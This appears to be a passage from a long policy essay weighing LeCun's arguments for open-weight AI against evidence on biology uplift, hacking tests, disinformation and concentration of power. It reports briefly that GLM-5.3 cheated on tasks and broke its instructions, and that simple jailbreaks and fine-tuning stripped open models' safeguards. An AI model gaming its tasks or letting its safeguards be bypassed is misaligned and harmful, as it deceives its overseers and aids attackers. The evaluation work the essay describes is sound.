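Ifri also connects R1 with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. OpenAI had said in January that DeepSeek might have used its models in this way. If open developers catch up by copying closed models, they depend on somebody else building those first. LeCun had little patience with such complaints. heise online's *Meta's head of AI* reports his talk to invited guests at a celebration of ten years of Meta's AI laboratory in Paris. He told them that some circles in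 Silicon Valley suffered from a superiority complex, and that in its final stage the patient assumes that anyone else with a good idea must have cheated. He was very probably thinking of DeepSeek. (Meta paid for the reporter's travel, as the article discloses.)

The same reporter quotes LeCun as saying at the summit that "governments should support open source AI". But he also told Meta's guests that "the future of AI will not be generative AI", because models that predict text or images cannot build up knowledge of the world. A minister might reasonably have asked why governments should pool their archives and supercomputers to train a kind of model he expected to become obsolete. His answer in 2026 was that language models are very good at storing and repeating knowledge, even though they aren't very smart. That is a fair case for building a shared store of knowledge, but it is more modest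 than the new "renaissance" he had promised the Security Council.

In one of his speeches around the summit, LeCun also accused Europe of trying to make open models illegal, which the AI Act does not do. The accusation was odd to make in Paris, because the French government had opposed the European Parliament's rules on foundation models and LeCun had sat on the French government's advisory committee.

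Bengio had chaired the International AI Safety Report, which came out on 29 January so that governments would have it before the summit. He drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, telling the *Guardian* that month that a closer race between developers was usually bad for safety, because a company with a close rival may have less room to be careful than one that is well ahead. When the summit ended, he wrote that leaders needed to take AI's major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed its chance to do so.

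Both arguments can be right. DeepSeek weakened a few American companies' hold on AI, as LeCun wanted, and probably also made those companies hurry.

### What the summit produced

France's aims for the summit were broad. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* refers to scientific foundations, solutions and standards for sustainable AI "in the public interest". About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a similarly broad final statement. One of its priorities was to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories did not define "open" or promise anything about model weights, so a government could sign the statement and still forbid Meta to publish its next model.

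| What LeCun had asked the Security Council for | What came out of Paris |
|---|---|
| Free and open foundation models | "Open" as one of several qualities that AI should have |
| Supercomputers in several regions | Large investment plans for France and the EU |
| Collections of the world's cultural material | Current AI, which planned to widen access to good datasets |
| A jointly trained universal model | No agreement |
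| Unified rules that do not hinder open models | A general wish for better coordination of governance |

The investment plans came closest to meeting LeCun's request for supercomputers. The European Commission said it would raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, and compared the plan to CERN, Europe's shared physics laboratory. But these centres were for Europe, and the Commission did not require their users to publish the models they trained.

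Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, began with $400 million in commitments and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It would pay for datasets, open-source tools and ways of measuring AI's effects on society. This funding serves some of the purposes LeCun had described to the Council, but the partnership's founders did not set out to train a universal model. Current AI later took part in the Tapestry workshop as a potential partner.

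ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) started with $27 million from backers including OpenAI and Google. It makes free software that helps websites find and report harmful material such as images of child abuse. Camille François of Columbia University, the first signatory of the Mozilla statement, helped found it. Openness helps here, as it does with Linux, because the people who run the software want it to work.

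The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement for reasons other than what it said about openness. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit against excessive regulation. He said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. LeCun had been saying much the same since 2023. But Vance also wanted American AI to remain the world's standard, which gave his government little reason to help build a common model with China.

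The organisers were familiar with LeCun's views. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had signed both of the 2023 letters he signed, the Mozilla statement and the executives' letter against Parliament's rules. She had also co-chaired the French committee he sat on. She therefore sympathised with some of his aims before she took the post, but this does not establish that he suggested the word "open", Current AI or anything else, and many other people at the summit wanted more open AI.

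### AI for Good, July 2025

LeCun spoke to a UN audience again in July 2025, at AI for Good, a Geneva summit organised by the International Telecommunication Union. According to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of his interview there, he again proposed that countries cooperate to train models on distributed data while keeping control of that data. He also expected a small number of open platforms to dominate AI.

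He also thought AI could reach human level within five to ten years, though probably through designs other than language models. Seven months earlier he had told the Security Council that systems surpassing humans would probably take a decade or two. The forecasts are compatible, since the later one was about matching humans rather than surpassing them. But if the Geneva forecast was right, governments had less time to decide which future models companies should be free to publish. He still expected built-in guardrails to make such systems safe.

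LeCun's interviewer pressed him on whether open models help a country's geopolitical rivals. He had told the Senate in 2023 that American companies would improve published models faster than adversaries could exploit them. DeepSeek made that claim harder to defend because, by his own account, the Chinese company had built on Llama, and its model was now better than Llama. Americans were free to use R1 in return, but they would benefit from the next version only if DeepSeek published it.

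The plan LeCun took to the Security Council added to the difficulty. Rivals would help train the joint model as well as download it, so it could not give the United States the lead he had promised the senators.

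## Has open release made AI safer or more dangerous?

LeCun told the Security Council that he saw no evidence that current AI was a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks, and that fears of AI disinformation had been overblown. He had already told the US Senate that open platforms are more secure because more people test and repair them. Models have become much stronger since he made these claims about the models of 2023 and 2024, and how well the claims hold up now depends on the kind of harm.

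### What outside testers found and who received the fix

Outsiders have found faults in open models. An American government testing centre found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in summer 2026, and found that it cheated on some tasks and broke its instructions (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, October 2026).

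Testers can find many such faults without the weights by giving a closed model the same tasks over the internet. But some research needs the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which LeCun welcomed at Bletchley under its earlier name, relies on them for part of its work on how models behave internally.

Researchers have also learned how to make open models harder to misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can make a model resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI used such techniques on the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. It also fine-tuned copies for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Other researchers have still disabled safeguards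 by retraining models on harmful examples.

All of this helps with the next model, but developers cannot make anyone install a fix on a downloaded copy, and products built on the old version inherit its flaws. Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model off their sites, which the safety report considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to a determined person. LeCun was right that openness helps people find faults, but it does less to get them fixed.

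Open models can also help protect other software. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to help defend itself during a 2026 security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

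An experiment with the Firefox browser supports Papadatos's point about speed. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's public code before the update reaches users. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave these fixes to GLM-5.3. The model identified the flaw each one repaired and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The test, run by the research group Epoch AI, was controlled and harmed nobody.

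The result complicates LeCun's comparison with Linux, where a community finds and repairs flaws in public. Firefox's users want the repair, but publishing it also shows attackers where the flaw is, and AI lets them exploit it before users receive the update. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them. A closed model with the same skill could be used to build the same attacks, but its host might notice and refuse the requests.

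### How to measure what an open model adds

LeCun's comparison with search engines is a claim about marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues worked out a method for testing such claims in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which appeared in March 2024. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the paper that came out of Mozilla and Columbia's first meeting, summarises its six steps. They are easiest to follow with an example, such as criminals who use an open model to write emails that pretend to come from a bank:

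1. Specify the threat. Who sends the emails, to whom, and what do they hope to steal?
2. Establish the existing risk. How much fraud of this kind would there be without open models?
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and the bank's own checks on payments.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. Do open models let criminals send more emails, or more convincing ones, than they otherwise could?
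5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

In this example the marginal risk may well be small, because writing the email was never the hard part and the filters work no matter who wrote it. The method also showed that people disagreed because earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. One study might show that a model could give dangerous instructions, while another covered whether anyone needed a model to find them.

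Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk low in some cases. For others, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to say how large it was. This gave LeCun less support than he might have wanted, because the lack of research undercut claims that open models were safe as well as claims that Llama 2 was dangerous.

Judging each model by its marginal risk can miss risk that builds up over many releases, because the baseline is what people can already do, including with the last open model. If each release raises the chance of some attack by 5%, each increase may look acceptable, but 14 releases would nearly double the chance. The safety report warns about this kind of accumulation.

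The fair way to judge how much risk an open model adds is to compare it with what attackers can actually get from closed models. A closed model may be able to plan a cyberattack, but its host may refuse to help, so an open model of the same ability could still add risk.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. The framework also warns that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because later fine-tuning can make the model more dangerous. It proposes new evaluations when circumstances change, although by then the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

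### The biology trial

When LeCun said in January 2024 that models did not help people plan biological attacks, he relied on a RAND study of planning on paper. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped people do the laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

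Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other, of 77, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They received safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

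The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, although this fell just short of statistical significance. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

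In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced their chance of success by as much as a quarter or more than doubled it.

This is the best evidence for LeCun's view of biology. As in his rocket engine example, instructions were only a small part of the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Between week two and the end of the study, participants who had AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

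The trial is weaker evidence than "no significant difference" suggests, because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. They also split the work into separate tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial cannot show whether a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

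The trial is also weak evidence about the newest models. Participants used closed models with their safety filters switched off, and these are a reasonable stand-in for open models of similar ability. Open models reached that level some months later, so the trial is probably some evidence about those available in early 2026. The best open model of December 2026 performs like a closed one released that September, more than a year after the trial began. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

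AI companies have been more cautious than LeCun. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Failing to rule this out is not evidence that the models would have given such help, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on the same safeguards.

### Hacking tests and attacks

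LeCun's comparison with a search engine works much less well for hacking than for biology, because a model can do the hacking itself, whereas a person has to carry out its biology advice in a laboratory.

AISI tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A successful attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse but cost only $1.19.

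Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better later that summer. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so six or seven times. NIST (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if told to and given initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a company with active defenders would be harder to attack.

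Z.ai first gave only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It held back the weights while it did safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This resembled the staged release that Seger and colleagues had recommended, but it was short, and Z.ai had published the weights by late September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models.

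Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have a commercial interest in this comparison. But AISI had reached a similar conclusion about earlier open models, whose safeguards hardly hindered its testers. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that GLM-5.3's abilities could help people who defend computer systems.

Those tests show what models can do, but the best evidence of how attackers are using them comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to models. Security professionals had developed such software to test their clients'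 defences. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission that October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

The NCSC's account partly supports LeCun. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But the agency also described the tools as "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little. An organisation might once have got away with forgetting an old password for years, but an attacker with these tools could find it in minutes, which search engines had not made possible for criminals.

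The share of the rise due to open weights is harder to determine. The NCSC mentioned open models and illegal resellers together and did not say how many attacks involved each. If attackers can easily buy stolen access to a closed model, withholding another model's weights achieves less. Axios reported that "open-source AI agents" were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but an agent's software can be open source while the model behind it is closed.

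The NCSC's tone changed within a week. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the agency warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Attackers may therefore soon be able to exploit unfamiliar weaknesses. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, had already warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

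This evidence as a whole counts against LeCun. Open models let unskilled people attempt attacks that once took experts' time, the models' safeguards do little to prevent this, and the agency that sees the attacks names open models as one cause. The harm so far has been an increase in a familiar kind of crime, which societies can reduce by maintaining their computers better, and nothing like the catastrophe that critics feared most in 2023.

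### Disinformation

LeCun's claim about disinformation has held up better. The safety report describes real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread. This may be partly because, as LeCun had argued, propaganda must pass through channels that other people control, so a person who can write a thousand versions of a false story still has to get someone to read one.

The evidence about what models could do is less reassuring. In experiments, AI-written text can change readers' beliefs as effectively as text written by people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models are becoming more persuasive and that more people are using them to research political questions. People who consult an assistant about an election have asked for its opinion and may trust it, unlike someone scrolling past a fake post. If assistants soon supply most of what people read, as LeCun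 expects, this influence will grow.

Propaganda made with a downloaded model is also easier to miss, because no hosting company can check what its customers are generating. LeCun was right that the predicted flood of propaganda had not arrived by 2024, but he was much less justified if he meant that it would not come.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure an open model's lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well and counting the days between the two. Raschka (2026) did this for 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that combines many tests. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

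Other estimates differ because they use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several since 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. CAISI, the American centre that tested DeepSeek's earlier models, put V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier, further than most of these estimates suggest, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

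| Date | What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
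| December 2026 | General ability | 93 days | Raschka |

The estimated lag of open models can double depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these estimates leave out models that companies use internally but have not released, so the true lag behind the best closed model is probably longer than the table suggests.

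A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla finds that the length of task closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74). Epoch AI, which put the lag at four months in May, compares the resulting gap in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

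The gap between open and closed models has still narrowed over the longer term. The second *International AI Safety Report* puts it at less than a year and says it shrank after the first edition in January 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba released stronger models. On hacking, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same but that open models had become much more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

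### What a short lag does to both arguments

In 2023 LeCun could defend the release of Llama 2 by saying that it was weak. That defence does not last when open models trail closed ones by only a few months. In April 2026 AISI tested two closed models and found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. Before the end of the year, anyone could download a model that matched a closed one released in June. Anyone who thinks open models are safe because they are weak must therefore be confident that today's best closed models would also be safe without their safeguards.

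A short lag is equally a problem for the critics, because withholding a dangerous model then delays an open equivalent by only a few months. One country could do little alone, according to the figures for December 2026. If every American company had stopped publishing weights, the best open model would still have been 93 days behind, because it was Chinese. If only the Chinese companies had stopped, the lag would have been about six months. The critics would need an agreement that covered both countries, and the Ditchley Park scientists had asked for something similar in 2023.

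A delay of a few months could still help. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the jump in April, only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. This is the company's account of its own programme, and the vulnerabilities were not necessarily repaired.

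The value of the delay depends on the threat. A software company can write and distribute a fix in days or weeks. Governments need much longer to stockpile vaccines or to make every supplier of synthetic DNA check its orders, so a lag of three to eight months would help them very little. In biology, the critics' case for withholding a dangerous model therefore depends on developers keeping it private for years, which none has yet shown to be possible.

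### Findings that should change minds

A larger version of the biology trial could test whether current models help people more than a search engine does, which is the test LeCun accepted on Fridman's podcast. If about 6% of people succeed without AI, the researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%. If the AI group did clearly better, such models would fail LeCun's own test. If the trial found no advantage, Seger and colleagues would have much less reason to withhold similar models on biological grounds, at least until the next generation of models.

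To judge how much open release contributes to hacking, investigators would need to record which models attackers use. If most attackers were buying stolen access to closed models, and would do so whether or not open ones existed, restricting open weights would prevent few attacks, and critics of open release should focus on those who resell the access. If most of the damage came from downloaded models whose closed equivalents refuse to help, LeCun's side could no longer say that openness adds little risk.

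A safeguard that survived fine-tuning should also change the critics' minds about many releases, because the developer could be confident that every copy would keep refusing harmful requests. But the safety report finds that testers still struggle to measure how robust such safeguards are, so a developer who had built one might not be able to prove it.

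## Do open models spread power, and whose interests do they serve?

A government might accept some extra hacking if a few companies would have too much power without open models. LeCun has long considered such concentrated power the greater danger. Richardson reports that in June 2026 LeCun told a UN audience that fears of extinction were largely invented and that the concentration of technological power was the real risk.

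LeCun argues that closed AI concentrates power, that its makers asked for safety rules in order to concentrate it, and that open weights disperse it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the companies could be sincere about the rules and still end up with too much power, and publishing weights could do little to reduce that power.

### The cut-off of June 2026

The clearest evidence that closed AI concentrates power came in June 2026, when the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The White House had cited a security flaw, but Anthropic disputed its severity. Export controls then forced the models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. A firm in Paris or Delhi that had built a product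 on Fable had no say in the decision. If it had been running downloaded weights on its own machines, the product would have kept working.

That month, LeCun condemned the ban at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, even though Anthropic is the company he attacks most often. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He compared the ban to suppressing the printing press, but did not expect it to have a very large effect.

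LeCun usually warns about a handful of companies having control, but here the US government held the power, and the company lost control too. Customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, which limited the damage. But those companies are also American, so switching did not make anyone less dependent on the US government.

### What the closed companies asked governments for

In his October 2023 posts, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. One way to test the charge is to look at what they requested.

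OpenAI asked for the most regulation. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) discussed an international agency to reduce existential risk from the most capable systems. OpenAI also wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. In June 2023 it sent the American government its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). According to Search Engine Journal's summary, the comment suggested that registration and licensing might be necessary for future models with significant risks. When officials asked about open weights the following spring, OpenAI (2024) replied that there were "many paths to safe and beneficial AI".

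Amodei was more hostile to open release. He told the Senate in July 2023 that a company hosting a model can monitor it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. He said a model released in an uncontrolled manner is "entirely out of your hands" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). In these remarks he argued against publishing strong models but did not ask for a ban. That autumn, Hassabis raised the issue of dangerous systems proliferating but did not propose a rule for open ones.

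None of these statements is a call for governments to outlaw open models in general. The companies may still have been acting in their own interest, because OpenAI gave up very little by exempting weak models. Meta was the open developer it had most reason to fear, and Meta's later models were the most likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI could have made the same proposal whether it wanted to hold Meta back or was worried about dangerous models.

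LeCun has since traced the alleged plot back to 2019. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had exaggerated the dangers since GPT-2 so that "open models would be made illegal, and he would stay in control". The Chinese news site 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) recounts the history. OpenAI, where Amodei was then vice-president of research, at first published only a smaller version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would mass-produce deceptive text. Cornell researchers later tested the credibility of the models' writing on a ten-point scale. The version with 774 million weights scored 6.72 and the full one 6.91, so withholding the larger model from people who already had the smaller one achieved little.

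Amodei may well have been too cautious about GPT-2, but the episode weakens LeCun's charge. In early 2019 OpenAI did not yet sell access to its language models, so it had no such business to protect from open competitors. Amodei seems to have worried about publishing weights before he had much commercial reason to, just as LeCun's defenders say LeCun favored publishing them before he had much commercial reason to. LeCun could answer that Amodei wanted control more than money, but someone afraid of misuse would also have held the model back.

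The companies had a better opportunity to suppress open models in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how companies responded with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict these models. Google and OpenAI signed it, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. They may have signed partly out of embarrassment, since Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) says they joined only after news coverage had focused on their absence.

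Anthropic did not sign the letter. LeCun had said at VivaTech that companies like it were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". Amodei replied to such accusations in a post Anthropic published on 27 July, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He did not accept the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

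Lobbying budgets do not show who was acting in bad faith. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed*, an Associated Press story from December 2023, describes technology leaders who called for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that would favour them. Meta, LeCun's employer, is also among the large spenders in Brussels, so if lobbying spending were proof of attempted capture, it would count against Meta too.

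### How a sincere rule can still protect large companies

If a government required safety tests costing $5 million per model, a company that spends $1 billion on training would pay 0.5% more, while a start-up that spends $20 million would pay 25% more. The rule would favour the large company, whatever the government intended. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which would remove most of this burden until one of them built a highly capable model.

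Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former adviser to the Trump administration, still accuses Amodei of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei wants the United States to stop powerful chips from reaching China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick wrote in a headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

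The headline exaggerates but is partly right. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that need advanced chips and, according to Anthropic, train their models on the answers of American ones. If Amodei's policies worked, there would probably be fewer strong open models, even without a ban. He says his main worry is an authoritarian government gaining permanent military superiority, and that whether the models are open makes no difference to this danger. He may be describing his motives honestly, but a Brazilian ministry waiting for the next Kimi model would still lose it if his policies worked.

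Anthropic's proposal would also bind Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that the proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one. The Financial Times found about five words per thousand on risk, regulation or restrictions in Anthropic's public statements in 2026, compared with 0.6 in OpenAI's. Critics say that these warnings helped to bring about the June ban, which has already subjected Anthropic to a similar power, so any attempt by the company to capture its regulator went very badly.

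Anthropic's conduct was still somewhat inconsistent. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, pointed out that Anthropic argued against government restrictions in June, when its own model was the target, but then would not sign a letter making the same argument for open models. Anthropic could reply that, as Amodei wrote, it disagreed with particular claims in the letter.

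The public record does not show that the closed companies sought safety rules to shut out competitors. LeCun's warning that such rules could have that effect is much stronger, and legislators can act on it without establishing the companies' motives, by setting thresholds high and helping small developers pay for tests. OpenAI itself wrote in 2026 that federal rules should not entrench incumbents.

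### What a country can do with the weights

When Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, introduced LeCun at the UN meeting in June 2026, he cautioned that "access is not the same as capability," according to the UN transcript. Gill wanted countries to pair open models with investment in skills, computing power and local companies, and mentioned a possible fund for the more than 90 countries most at risk of being left behind.

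| What a country wants | What the weights give it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A service that no foreign supplier can switch off | A copy that keeps working | Computers and electricity |
| An assistant in its own languages | A model that it can fine-tune | Texts in those languages and skilled staff |
| A service for millions of people | The same copy | A data centre |
| Next year's better model | Nothing | A developer willing to publish one, or the means to train its own |

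Hardware is an obstacle to running large open models. In October 2026 Meta published a model with 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it at home on two Apple desktop computers, which together have about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. The model would fill 1,632 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the user has to compress it to roughly one byte per weight.

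The model uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token, so at one byte per weight it must read 42 gigabytes from memory. Each computer reads about 1,200 gigabytes a second, so the two computers can produce at most about 57 tokens a second (2,400 ÷ 42) if they share the work evenly. That is fast enough for one person, but a health service with thousands of simultaneous users would need a data centre, and many poorer countries would have to rent one from abroad.

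Data is just as scarce. Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a panel at the AI summit in India that February, where speakers said that more than 80% of the world's datasets were skewed towards developed countries and that less than 2% represented sub-Saharan Africa. A team in Senegal can fine-tune an open model, but someone has to record, transcribe or write the Wolof it will learn from. The panel also named energy, computing power and talent as barriers, and downloading an open model provides none of them.

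Countries with money and researchers can go further and build their own models. At VivaTech, LeCun mentioned national models from Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. He told the UN audience that such models were "good" but "not at the top". Open weights make a country safer from suddenly losing access and let it adapt the models it has, but they do not make it a leading developer.

### The companies that make and host open models

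Start-ups in rich countries are among the main beneficiaries of open models. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups in Silicon Valley. He said that a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models from China and elsewhere. Godfrey speaks for the companies concerned, but it is plausible that a small firm would struggle if it had to pay a competitor for every request.

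Most of the companies that make the leading open models are Chinese. Axios described open weights in July 2026 as "a category currently dominated by China", and in December the best American open model trailed the best closed models by nearly twice as long as Moonshot's did. LeCun told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted the basic models to come from America. Openness did weaken the hold of a few Californian firms, as he had hoped, but much of the influence passed to developers in Beijing and Hangzhou. A country that builds on their models starts from training data that they chose, and it gets the next version only if they publish it and both governments allow it. Users outside the United States and China are still better off with two groups of suppliers than with one.

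Large American companies also profit from open models that they did not make. Jensen Huang, who led the July letter, runs Nvidia, which sells chips that anyone can use to run such models. In its announcement, Meta directs people who want Muse Spark Open to services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. If a country's developers all run their free models on those companies' machines, the companies keep a good deal of power over them, because they can raise prices or close accounts. LeCun's comparison with newspapers leaves out this kind of power, which the owner of a printing works can have over the papers printed there.

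### Why Meta published its models, and why it stopped

Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's commercial reasons for publishing its model weights in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (Bender, 2026) summarises them. He argued that Meta gave up little by publishing the weights, because its business did not depend on keeping them to itself. Meta also needed others to use Llama. If it were the only user, Zuckerberg wrote, no ecosystem would develop and the company would do "no better than the closed variants of Unix", the commercial operating systems that lost out to Linux.

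Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models. A good free model therefore hurts them more than it hurts Meta, and outside developers who build tools for Meta's models save it work. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, says that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry even as its rivals captured more revenue. These incentives are compatible with a sincere belief in openness, but Meta's policy could change if its interests did.

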